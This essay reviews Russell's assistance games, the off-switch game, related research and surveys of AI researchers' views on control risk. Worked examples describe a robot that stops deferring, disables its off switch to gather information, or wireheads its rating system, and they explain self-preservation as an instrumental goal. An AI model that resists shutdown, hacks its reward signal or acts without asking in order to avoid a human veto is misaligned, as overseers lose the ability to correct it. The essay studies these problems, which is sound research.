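Suppose Robbie waits and Harriet knows what she wants. There is a 0.6 chance that the booking is good for her, with an average value of 30, and she lets it go ahead. There is a 0.4 chance that it is bad, with an average value of −20, and she stops it. Waiting is therefore worth

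0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

Waiting gains 8 points over booking at once, which is the harm that Harriet's veto prevents. Like the taxi with the averaged numbers, a robot that was certain the booking was worth 10 would gain nothing from asking her. If there were any chance that she would refuse by mistake, it would do worse by asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. An earlier approach, which altered the robot's utility function, had at best made the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and turning itself off. In the off-switch game, the robot has an incentive to keep the switch working, because being switched off is evidence that its plan was bad.

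People make mistakes, however. If Harriet decides wrongly with probability e, whatever the stakes, waiting is worth

(1 − e) × 18 + e × (−8) = 18 − 26e.

This exceeds 10 only while e is below 8/26, or about 0.31. When e is 0.5, Harriet's answer carries no information. She is then a random hazard like the one facing the coffee robot, and waiting is worth 5.

"The Off-Switch Game" uses a milder model of human error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. If Harriet makes such errors about 14% of the time, waiting is still worth about 16.5, compared with 14.4 if her errors are unrelated to the stakes. But sometimes the robot should not defer at all. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

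### When the robot stops asking

Robbie has less reason to ask as he learns more about Harriet. In the following table, his best estimate of the booking's value stays at 10 while the range of values he considers possible narrows.

| Range Robbie considers possible | Book at once | Wait, if Harriet never errs | Waiting is better while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 0.31 |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 0.10 |
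| −2 to 22 | 10 | 10.08 | 0.008 |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | never |

Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* pictures the machine's goal as written inside a sealed envelope. The machine guesses that the goal is to make paperclips, and people can stop it by telling it that the guess is wrong. This works only while the machine thinks people know more than it does about what the envelope contains.

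If Robbie has become confident because he has learned what Harriet wants, she loses little when he stops asking. The danger is that he becomes confident and is wrong. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that always doubts itself is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors found that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and that extra uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from. So the robot is most likely to let itself be switched off while it knows little, and much less likely to once it has years of data, when it may also be more capable.

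A robot can be confident and wrong because its designers gave it the wrong starting probabilities. Suppose they considered price and location but not noise, so Robbie thinks the booking must be worth between 5 and 15. Harriet can't sleep beside a motorway, so the booking is worth −30 to her. When she reaches for the switch, every possibility Robbie recognizes implies that she is making a mistake. Like the taxi that never considered tunnels, he can't learn otherwise. Ryan Carey pointed out in 2018 that such errors can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Russell attaches conditions on the robot's prior probabilities to his guarantee, but to meet them designers must allow for things they haven't thought of. This is a milder version of the problem of writing a complete objective, because designers still have to allow for every consideration but no longer have to give each one the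 right weight.

The robot also needs a good model of human error. If Robbie believes Harriet is wrong 40 per cent of the time, he values waiting at 7.6 and books at once. If she is actually wrong only 5 per cent of the time, waiting would have been worth 16.7. Some disobedience helps people, though. *The Veto Variable* summarizes work by Smitha Milli, Russell and others showing that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can do better for them than one that follows literal instructions. This advantage depends on a good model of the person.

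Even a simple misreading can leave a person with no way to correct the machine. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot taking turns to build one of two block shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. If the human wants an L, the next block can go on top or at the side, but if she wants the other shape, it must go at the side. The robot initially gives the other shape a probability of 0.3. She places her block at the side. A robot using standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that someone building an L would do this half the time, so it raises the probability of the other shape only to about 0.46. Because an L is still more likely, the robot completes one. It would also complete an L if she put her block on top.

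Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this with a robot that expects the person to be teaching it. Someone who wanted an L would make that clear by building upwards, so when she places a block at the side, the robot concludes that she wants the other shape. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough whenever each goal has an action that distinguishes it from the others. They still consider assistance games in general too hard to solve while a robot is working.

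The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper Russell co-wrote, drop that assumption. In their example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

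| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer has version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The human gains on average but loses her veto in half the cases, even though she is perfectly rational and the assistant has exactly the same objective.

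Garber and his co-authors also found cases in which giving the human more information, or the assistant less, makes the assistant defer less often, so designers can't assume that better-informed supervisors will always get more deference. The model also assigns no penalty to asking. If interrupting Harriet carried a penalty of more than 8 points, Robbie would be right to book the room without asking.

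Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors raised another difficulty themselves. If the robot can learn about the objective in some other way, it may disable the switch, gather the information and then decide alone.

All these results assume a robot that is already trying to serve the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that building such a robot is a difficult open problem. A developer can write the first principle into a game by giving both players the same reward function, but a trained system may learn a different goal. The off-switch theorem explains why a machine with the right goal and the right uncertainty would accept correction, but not how to build one.

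### Whether preferences are the right target

Russell's list of open problems includes much of the case against relying on preferences. People act against what they want. If a machine watched someone lose at chess and assumed she was rational, it might conclude that she wanted to lose. People also disagree, so a machine that affects many of them needs a way to weigh their preferences against each other. And preferences change, so the machine must decide whether to serve Harriet's preferences in 2022 or her preferences in 2035.

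Sometimes there may be no settled preference to learn. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) notes that people often bring a task to an AI assistant without a fully formed goal, and trains models to help them work one out. Someone who asks for a logo may find out what she likes only by looking at several. Russell says that assistance games can include humans who don't know their own preferences, but a model in which the person gradually discovers a fixed preference θ differs from one in which the conversation helps to create it. In the second case, the machine has some influence over what it will later count as success.

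Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a more basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that preferences do not fully capture human values. They think an AI system should instead meet standards that suit its social role and that the people affected would negotiate. Russell could reply that people prefer assistants who meet such standards. His definition of preferences is broad enough to allow this, but a definition that broad gives little guidance on how a machine should learn the standards or who should settle them.

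*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but, as its title suggests, drops the assumption that people can rank every pair of outcomes. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) presents a method that doesn't infer the person's goal. Its coding assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the design decisions to the programmer. This avoids many errors about what they want but limits the assistant to help that would suit almost anyone.

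### From ten goals to 10^400

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, and most of the early experiments had about ten possible goals or fewer. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) described the games as previously intractable and offered a faster method, using the example of a human and a robot preparing a meal.

In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell, built a much larger assistance game in a version of Minecraft. A human sees the plan of a house and starts building it, while an assistant tries to help without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400. Both players gain a point for each correct block placed or removed and lose a point for each incorrect one.

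A standard reinforcement-learning method failed because most of the assistant's guesses early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates what the finished house will look like and what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses those estimates to choose the assistant's actions. The researchers also needed a realistic simulated human to train it with, so they combined planning with imitation of five people they had recorded over 18 building sessions.

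In tests on new houses, the simulated human needed about 245 building actions when working alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about 26 per cent of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper reduced the human's actions only to 241. In a study with real people, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that the assistant often removed similar misplaced blocks after they removed one.

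This is good evidence that uncertainty about the goal can make an assistant more useful, and that large assistance games are not hopeless. It is weak evidence about whether people can keep control of such an assistant. The human had a complete plan in view, the scoring matched that plan exactly, and the assistant had no off switch. The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with a full version of learning from human feedback, the usual way of training language models, because that method was hard to apply to the game.

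In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), again including Russell, study a human and an assistant who play many rounds, with preferences that may differ from round to round. Their learning methods bring the pair's average reward to at least about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The researchers also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. The guarantee requires the human to follow a learning method too, which real people may not do. It also assumes that preferences don't change in response to the assistant, so it doesn't cover a machine that alters what people want.

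### Adoption

Mainstream practice has not adopted Russell's programme. Laidlaw and his co-authors, who support it, wrote in 2025 that pretraining, imitation and learning from human feedback had come to dominate the training of general assistants, and called assistance games "poorly studied". They blamed the difficulty of planning under uncertainty and the need for an accurate model of the human. Developers also have a commercial reason to delay, because uncertainty about the objective makes a system more complicated and may bring little benefit while they can still correct their products cheaply.

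Researchers have begun to apply parts of the proposal to language models. Laidlaw and his co-authors left that work for the future, but suggested treating chat messages as the players' actions, hiding a description of the task from the assistant, and having another model judge whether the assistant completed the task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the assistance game to conversation, so that an assistant can weigh what it would learn from asking a question. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) removes details from a full description of an image and rewards an assistant for recovering them by questioning simulated users, some of which imitate people losing patience. The researchers then tested the assistant with real people.

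These projects bring the second and third principles into ordinary AI research, where asking a good question makes a product better. They have less to do with Russell's original reason for wanting uncertainty, which was to give machines a reason to let people switch them off. An assistant can learn to ask what colour the car in a picture should be without gaining any such reason.

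## Why a flaw in the field's definition suited researchers

Assistance games gave researchers who accepted Russell's criticism something to work on, but they had to accept the criticism first. He presented the danger as a mistake in how their own field defines its task. Social scientists call the choice of how to present a risk its framing, and Russell's had at least six features that should have suited AI researchers. He recommends only one of them, the comparison with bridges, as a way to change his colleagues' minds. His slides show that he also thought about which beliefs put colleagues off and what they would want to do once they agreed. It is an inference from his writing that his mathematics, textbook and present-day examples helped him. Finding out how researchers responded would require evidence from surveys and interviews.

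### Familiar mathematics from a familiar author

In his 2015 answer for Edge, Russell started from a definition his colleagues already used, which was to maximize the expected value of a given utility function. They needed no new concept to follow his next point, that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". If the utility function is wrong, an algorithm can get better at maximizing it and still make bad decisions.

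The same vocabulary also applies to classifiers, whose builders may never think of them as agents. In his 2019 slides, Russell describes a photo-labelling program whose uniform loss matrix assigns the same loss to every kind of mistake. The program labels a person as a gorilla, and its makers spend millions on the public relations disaster. He proposes a program that treats the loss from each mistake as uncertain and can answer "don't know".

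A researcher can check the following example without having any opinion about superintelligence. Suppose a program that labels photos estimates a 0.98 chance that a photo shows an animal and a 0.02 chance that it shows a person, and answering "don't know" has a loss of 0.5. If every mistake has a loss of 1, the label "animal" has an expected loss of only 0.02, so the program uses it. Now suppose the program estimates a 0.1 chance that labelling a person as an animal has a loss of 1,000 instead of 1. The expected loss from that mistake is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9, so the expected loss from the label "animal" rises to 0.02 × 100.9, or about 2. The program now answers "don't know", and it can ask people which mistakes matter.

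Russell clearly wrote for people who knew the mathematics, though he never claims that it persuaded them to listen. In an early set of slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he proposes theorems about "probably approximately aligned learning". The phrase echoes "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard guarantee that a program with enough examples will probably be nearly right.

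His textbook may also have helped. When Ford asked him to define AI in *Architects of Intelligence*, Russell gave much the same definition as his book, but later in the interview he said that "we have made a slight mistake in the way that we define AI". Researchers who had taught from the book could accept this correction from its author without conceding anything to an outsider. This is also an inference, and it probably holds less well for deep-learning researchers, since Russell said in the same interview that it was "a complete pipe dream" to expect deep learning alone to build a factory.

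### What researchers did not have to believe

Some researchers dismissed the danger because they thought it depended on false claims. In his early slides, Russell lists several of these claims as misconceptions, including that superintelligence is imminent, that it would need armies of robots, and that machines would spontaneously become malevolent. He answers the last with "One need assume only competent decision making". His public lecture in Cambridge, which had the same title as the slides, also addressed many common misconceptions about the risks, according to Krakovna's *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (2015).

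The argument doesn't require machines to be conscious either. Russell told 80,000 Hours that consciousness has no bearing on safety, although it would matter a great deal for whether machines had rights. He removed these premises deliberately, which probably made the argument easier to accept because it gave his colleagues fewer premises to reject.

The argument needs some forecast of superhuman AI, though not a date. In his early slides, Russell concedes that few AI researchers think superintelligence is imminent, and asks only whether there is a "non-negligible possibility in the medium term". A researcher who thinks the chance is practically zero can still set aside the catastrophic part of the argument. Russell assumes even less in the abstract of his 2022 essay, where he says the standard model will become "progressively untenable in real-world applications". If he is right, researchers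 would gradually run into the problem in their own products.

Russell could therefore begin with systems already in use or nearly ready to sell. In January 2017 slides giving reasons for optimism, he pointed out that even "subintelligent" systems need value alignment when they work around people, and that companies have strong economic incentives to provide it. Nobody would buy a personal assistant that misunderstood its owner in the ways he described to Ford, such as by booking a $20,000-a-night hotel room or canceling a meeting with the vice president because of a dentist's appointment.

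Russell uses these examples to support his diagnosis, and does not say that they persuade researchers better than distant scenarios do. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, came closer to saying so when he explained that he now recommended *Human Compatible* before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, partly because Russell's book engaged much more with how AI systems look today. But Wiblin already took the risk seriously, so his preference is weak evidence of what would persuade sceptical researchers.

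### Bridges that stay up

Russell himself explained this in terms of professional competence. He told Ford that the AI community has to recognize uncontrollable AI as bad AI, just as "a bridge that falls down is simply not a good bridge". Civil engineers do not boast that their bridges stay up, because the word "bridge" already implies it. He thought the field's prospects would be much brighter if everyone in AI came to see control as a necessary part of good AI.

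Russell had already made the comparison in his January 2017 slides, where the civil engineer appears directly under the question "Can we change the way AI defines itself?" In the earlier slides, he compares control with containment, an ordinary part of nuclear fusion research, and writes, "It isn't 'Ethics of AI', it's common sense!"

Presenting the problem as a flaw in the field's definition might appeal to an engineer because a flaw is hers to fix, and she can fix it without joining a movement or turning against her field. If she hears that her work is unethical, she may feel accused or leave the matter to ethicists.

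Russell also appeals to researchers' interests. He told Ford that there is no better way to kill the field of AI than a major control failure, just as the nuclear industry killed itself through Chernobyl and Fukushima. This directly answers Lanier's worry that frightening stories would eventually cost researchers their funding.

The bridge comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. LeCun's remark about cars without brakes also treats safety as part of competence, but he concluded that competent engineers would take care of it. Civil engineers know how to keep bridges up because they have built many and studied the ones that fell. Russell believes AI researchers do not yet know how to keep a very capable machine under control, and the comparison gives them no reason to agree. Success is also easier to judge for a bridge, since everyone wants it to stand. A recommendation algorithm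 that raises advertising revenue may be good for the company that runs it and bad for its users.

### "OK, I give in! Now what?"

In his 2017 slides, Russell gave this line to an imaginary colleague who had run out of objections. He clearly thought that a researcher who accepted his critique would want something to work on. The claim that the open problems themselves attracted researchers is again an inference.

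Russell proposed that theorists define a formal problem, assume that the machine solves it arbitrarily well, and prove that the human is better off with the machine than without it. They would then make the problem more realistic, step by step.

One of Russell's examples is wireheading, in which a reinforcement learner takes over the mechanism that issues its rewards. He blames the mathematical framework for treating the reward signal as the reward itself. Suppose a self-driving taxi learns from its passengers' ratings. If its goal is to get high ratings, its best strategy is to break into the rating system and give itself five stars. But if it treats the ratings as evidence of what passengers want, it learns nothing from stars it gave itself and loses information by interfering.

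Another problem arises when a machine has several owners. The economist John Harsanyi showed that if the owners share the same beliefs about the future, any policy that cannot be improved for one of them without hurting another maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. In his 2019 slides, Russell cites a result he obtained with Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai that if the owners' beliefs differ, the weights must shift toward the owners whose predictions come true.

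Suppose Ann and Ben share a robot that starts by giving their preferences equal weight. Ann thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.8, and Ben thinks it is 0.4. If it rains, their weights are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.4, so Ann's preferences get two-thirds of the weight. If it stays dry, the ratio is 0.2 to 0.6, and Ben's get three-quarters. Both can agree to this beforehand because each expects an average weight of about 0.58 instead of 0.5. But the robot will gradually do less for whoever is worse at predicting, which its owners might not like once it happens.

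Russell suggested that more practical researchers work on personal assistants, smart homes, and simulated environments where disasters could happen without hurting anyone. They could work on any of these without taking a position on when superhuman AI would arrive.

### Russell's replies to his colleagues

Russell answered researchers who saw no problem to solve in his IEEE Spectrum article, which he based on a chapter of *Human Compatible*. These are the main dismissals and his replies:

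| Dismissal | Russell's reply |
|---|---|
| Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. | This argument hardly merits refutation. |
| People can always switch the machine off. | A superintelligent machine will have thought of that. One might as well plan to beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. |
| Superhuman AI is probably impossible (a report by the AI100 project). | The report gives no evidence. It is as if leading cancer biologists announced that they had always known there would never be a cure. |
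| It is too far off, like overpopulation on Mars (Andrew Ng). | The field is already working toward it. A better comparison is a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. |
| Fear of AI is Luddism (Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI). | Turing, Wiener and Bill Gates all raised concerns, and nuclear engineers who want to control fission are not Luddites. |
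| Talk of risk ignores the benefits (Etzioni and Mark Zuckerberg). | There will be no benefits unless people deal with the risks. |
| An advanced society's culture of safety will prevent disasters (Pinker). | Such a culture works because people point out possible failures. |
| Machines will lack destructive emotions unless people build them in (LeCun). | Machines will pursue self-preservation anyway, as a means to whatever objective they have. |
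| A sufficiently intelligent machine will find the right goals by itself. | A self-driving car does not start refusing addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver. |

Russell is most convincing when he argues that accidents can reduce a technology's benefits. He points out that between 1991 and 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate it had reached just before Chernobyl. A researcher who wants AI to succeed therefore has a reason to care about accidents. Other causes also slowed nuclear power, but his point holds as long as accidents caused some of the decline.

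His reply about the off switch is weaker. AlphaGo beats people because it is already far better at Go than they are. One can conclude that a machine would beat people at keeping itself on only by assuming that it is far better at that too.

Russell is also somewhat unfair to AI100. The sentence he quotes says that a "race of superhuman robots" is not on the horizon "or probably even possible", which is more hedged and more specific than a claim that human-level AI is impossible. He suspects that the statement came mainly from tribalism, researchers' instinct to defend AI against perceived attacks. He may be right, but he offers no evidence about why the report's writers believed what they wrote.

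Russell's reply to Pinker fits the framing best, because he adds that "the standard model is the failure mode". He is reporting a fault as an engineer would, which makes him part of the culture of safety that Pinker trusts.

### Three other framings for the same audience

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* starts much further from a researcher's daily work. The reader must first take seriously the idea that machines could far surpass people in general intelligence, and then accept his orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom wants people to work out how to control such a machine before anyone builds one.

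Russell accepts much of this but presents it as a technical error. In his interview with Wolchover (2015), he used Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the planet into paperclips to raise the question "what utility function do you give it?" He thus treated a philosopher's thought experiment as a case of choosing the wrong utility function, a kind of mistake that researchers had made themselves.

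*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and others, stays closest to ordinary machine learning. It describes accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. A cleaning robot might knock over a vase because its objective does not mention vases. The paper sets out five research problems, two of which come from a wrong objective, and suggests experiments for each. It avoids relying on superintelligence because Amodei and his colleagues thought that doing so made discussions of accidents needlessly speculative.

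In 2022 Steinhardt, by then a professor at Berkeley, published a series of blog posts called *More Is Different for AI*. He contrasted an engineering approach, which extrapolates from current systems, with a philosophical one, which reasons about very advanced systems through thought experiments. He argued that engineers should give thought experiments more weight because larger systems can behave in qualitatively new ways. GPT-3, for instance, could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, which smaller models did poorly. But he also thought the philosophical side undervalued experiments.

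| Framing | What the reader must accept first | What the reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's flawed definition | People cannot write complete objectives, and stronger optimizers make the omissions more harmful | Rebuild AI's methods without assuming a known objective |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Machines may far surpass people and could have almost any goal | Solve the control problem before anyone builds such a machine |
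| *Concrete Problems* | Poorly designed learning systems can cause accidents | Run experiments on five specific problems |
| *More Is Different* | Larger systems can behave in qualitatively new ways | Use thought experiments as well as current evidence to anticipate failures |

Researchers can accept Russell's premises more easily than Bostrom's, but Russell asks more of them than Amodei and his co-authors do. Amodei's group lets researchers keep their methods and add a new set of experiments, while Russell wants them to replace an assumption on which those methods rest.

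Russell's diagnosis covers both small and large failures. A researcher could make good progress on vases without ever thinking about catastrophe, but if she accepts Russell's account of the vase, she has a reason to ask what the same omission would do in a much more capable machine. His argument starts from a point of existing agreement. Steinhardt noted that people who take the engineering approach already consider misaligned objectives an important problem because of recommendation systems, and people who take the philosophical approach agree because of arguments like Bostrom's.

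### What the framing costs

Telling researchers that their field's basic assumption is wrong is likely to make them defensive, even when it is done politely, and Russell has not always been polite. He described the flaw to Ford as a "slight mistake", but later told 80,000 Hours that it was a reason to "rip out everything we know about AI and start again". The two statements are compatible, because a small change to a definition can require a large change in methods. However, a researcher who has worked on those methods for twenty years will probably focus more on the second.

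He also called his opponents "AI denialists" in his interview with Ford, and then complained in IEEE Spectrum about "tribal name-calling". In 2020 he presented the argument at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in a talk titled "How Not to Destroy the World with AI" (Carnegie Council, 2020). That title might well make AI researchers feel accused, a reaction Russell's comparison with bridges was supposed to avoid.

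Researchers can also answer the appeal to competence by saying that they are already competent and fix bad objectives when they find them. Russell partly anticipated this answer in his Edge essay, where he asked why a wrong utility function was not the AI system's fault, since people would blame him if he behaved that way. A practitioner can reply that the developer is at fault and will correct the function.

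Russell cited the flash crash of May 2010 to Ford as a warning of what can go wrong once machines operate in the real world. Trading algorithms wiped more than a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. But most of the losses reversed the same day, and American regulators then introduced automatic pauses in trading for individual shares. A practitioner could use the same event to show that people notice such failures and repair them.

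Finally, Russell offers theory to a field that has recently advanced mostly by experiment. He wants AI to be "provably" beneficial, and his 2019 slides list theoretical work as "continuing" but practical work only as "initiating". He told Ford that deep learning's success was still "a kind of magic", because researchers were only beginning to understand why it worked. Many were content to use it anyway. When the researcher Ali Rahimi called for more rigour in machine learning in 2017, LeCun answered that this kind of attitude had led the field to abandon neural networks for over ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked.

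An experimenter who knows that history has reason to distrust anyone who wants to settle the theory first. Russell's best answer is that some failures may leave no chance to try again. But this can persuade only the researchers who need persuading least, those who already believe such failures are possible.

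## What surveys and interviews show about researchers' response

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. In at least the first three, it showed some respondents a passage from Russell's 2014 essay "Of Myths and Moonshine", which gives an early version of his argument, and asked what they thought of it.

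### A passage from Russell and three questions

The question introduces the passage as Stuart Russell's summary of an argument for why highly advanced AI might pose a risk. Russell says the main concern is AI's ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". A utility function that people presumably wrote defines quality. He argues that this function may not match human values, which are hard to pin down, and that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and acquire resources because both help it complete its task. He then gives the argument about k of n variables and ends by comparing the problem to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

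Respondents then say whether the argument points at an important problem. They also compare that problem with others in AI, rating how valuable it is to work on today and how hard it is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 answers. AI Impacts had asked the same questions in 2016 and 2022.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
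| A very important problem | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| Among the most important problems in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Harder than other problems in AI | 23% | 31% | 36% |
| Much harder than other problems in AI | 10% | 26% | 21% |

The first two rows add up to 39% in 2016, 58% in 2022 and 54% in 2023. Respondents read the same passage each time, so its framing can't explain the rise after 2016. Between 2016 and 2022, Russell published *Human Compatible* and revised his textbook, but language models also improved greatly, and the surveys can't separate the effects of the two.

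The small fall after 2022 probably means little. AI Impacts asks most of its questions of only a random subset of respondents, and in 2022 about 150 people answered each question about human extinction. If a similar number answered Russell's question, the 58% has a margin of error of about eight points. It is more surprising that agreement didn't rise, because ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI appeared between the two surveys.

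AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio described them in detail in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. Neither AI Impacts' summary nor Portfolio's article gives a result for Russell's question, so it is unclear whether the survey asked it again.

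### Important, but not more worth working on

Most respondents in 2023 called Russell's problem at least very important, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI. Earlier surveys showed the same gap. In 2016, only about 8% thought it more valuable and 63% thought it less valuable. By 2022, these figures were 27% and 40%.

Part of the gap comes from how the questions measure importance and value. Respondents could call any number of problems very important, but the value question asked them to compare this problem with others. Someone who thinks AI has ten very important problems, including this one, has no reason to put it ahead of the other nine. The importance answer that does rank the problem, "among the most important problems in the field", was chosen by 5% in 2016, when 8% thought the problem more valuable to work on than others. In 2022,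 the figures were 21% and 27%. These may not be the same people, but the percentages are close enough to make the gap seem much less strange.

The question about value also includes the word "today". In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A researcher who expects such machines to be decades away can accept Russell's argument and still think work on it would be premature, as Andrew Ng did when he compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars.

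Difficulty may discourage people too, since 57% thought the problem was harder than others in AI. A commenter on the newsletter thezvi suggested that researchers may believe alignment can't be solved yet, or ever. Research careers depend on getting results, so this belief would explain why someone who considers a problem important still works on something else. Russell's answer to the difficulty was to offer problems that people could start on, such as assistance games. But the passage in the survey contains only his diagnosis, so the results can't show whether his proposal makes the problem more attractive to work on.

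Researchers were much more willing to see other people do the work. In 2023, 70% of respondents said society should give AI safety research more priority, and Portfolio puts the figure for the next survey at 72%. However, AI Impacts defined that research broadly, to include making algorithms easier to interpret and studying how policy could spread the benefits of AI. A researcher could therefore support more of it without accepting Russell's critique.

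### How much the wording matters

The survey question favors Russell in several ways. It names him, so some respondents may have deferred to him because he wrote their textbook, although others may have reacted against him. It includes no counterargument, such as LeCun's point that competent engineers would add safeguards. Three of the five answers about importance begin with "yes". Because every respondent read the same passage, the results don't show whether Bostrom's version of the argument, or one with no named author, would have done better or worse.

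The passage also joins two claims that researchers may not find equally plausible. In another part of the 2023 survey, respondents rated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Respondents rated taking actions to attain power the least likely trait, and it was the only one with a median answer below an even chance. These answers don't directly measure views on misspecification or self-preservation, but they suggest that many respondents find the King Midas half of Russell's passage easier to believe than the coffee-robot half. Someone who accepted only the first half could still answer that the argument points at a very important problem.

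Answers elsewhere in the survey changed a great deal with the wording. The combined forecast was 2047 for machines that could do every task, but 2116 when AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead. Grace and colleagues also cite research by Karger and others, who found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

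One comparison within the survey bears directly on Russell's approach. In 2023 AI Impacts gave respondents one of three questions about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment:

| Question | People asked | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
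| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second answer should be no higher than the first. The difference in means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Respondents seem to have found the danger more probable when the question included a mechanism. Russell also describes a mechanism, and the survey result is some reason to think this helps persuade researchers, though the effect is small and would presumably help any author who explained how the harm comes about.

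Grace reads the same results differently, arguing in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its robustness. She and her colleagues stress that answers about extinction stayed fairly close across four questions, with medians of 5% or 10%. This is a good defence against the charge that one loaded phrase produced the alarming figures. Russell's question has only ever had one wording, so the defence doesn't apply to it.

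Critics also point out that only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached in 2023 took part. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI never opened the survey and would have answered differently. If the 85% who didn't take part were half as likely as those who did to call Russell's problem at least very important, the figure for the whole group would be 0.15 × 54 + 0.85 × 27, or about 31%, instead of 54%.

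Grace and her colleagues took several steps to prevent this. They described the survey only vaguely in the invitations, so people could not easily use its topic to decide whether to respond, and they offered a $50 reward after a trial showed that it brought in many more people. They looked for differences between those who responded and those who didn't, and found none large enough to affect the results much. A response rate of 15% is also normal for a survey of this size. These steps make a fall from 54% to 31% unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller one. The fourth survey had a response rate of 10%, and its authors think it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts recruits.

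### What researchers say without a prompt

Researchers at University College London asked a much more open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 survey responses from the summer of 2024. They had invited a random selection of nearly 100,000 authors of AI papers. Of the respondents, 3,718 answered the question in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into 51 categories, including one for answers they couldn't classify.

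Malicious use was the most common answer (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control accounted for 4.0% of the answers and existential risk for 3.4%, a smaller share than hype.

O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a correction to the AI Impacts surveys. They describe AI Impacts as focused on existential risk. They object that it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and asks them to estimate the probability of extinction, which in their view hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. They conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology and worry about what people will do with it.

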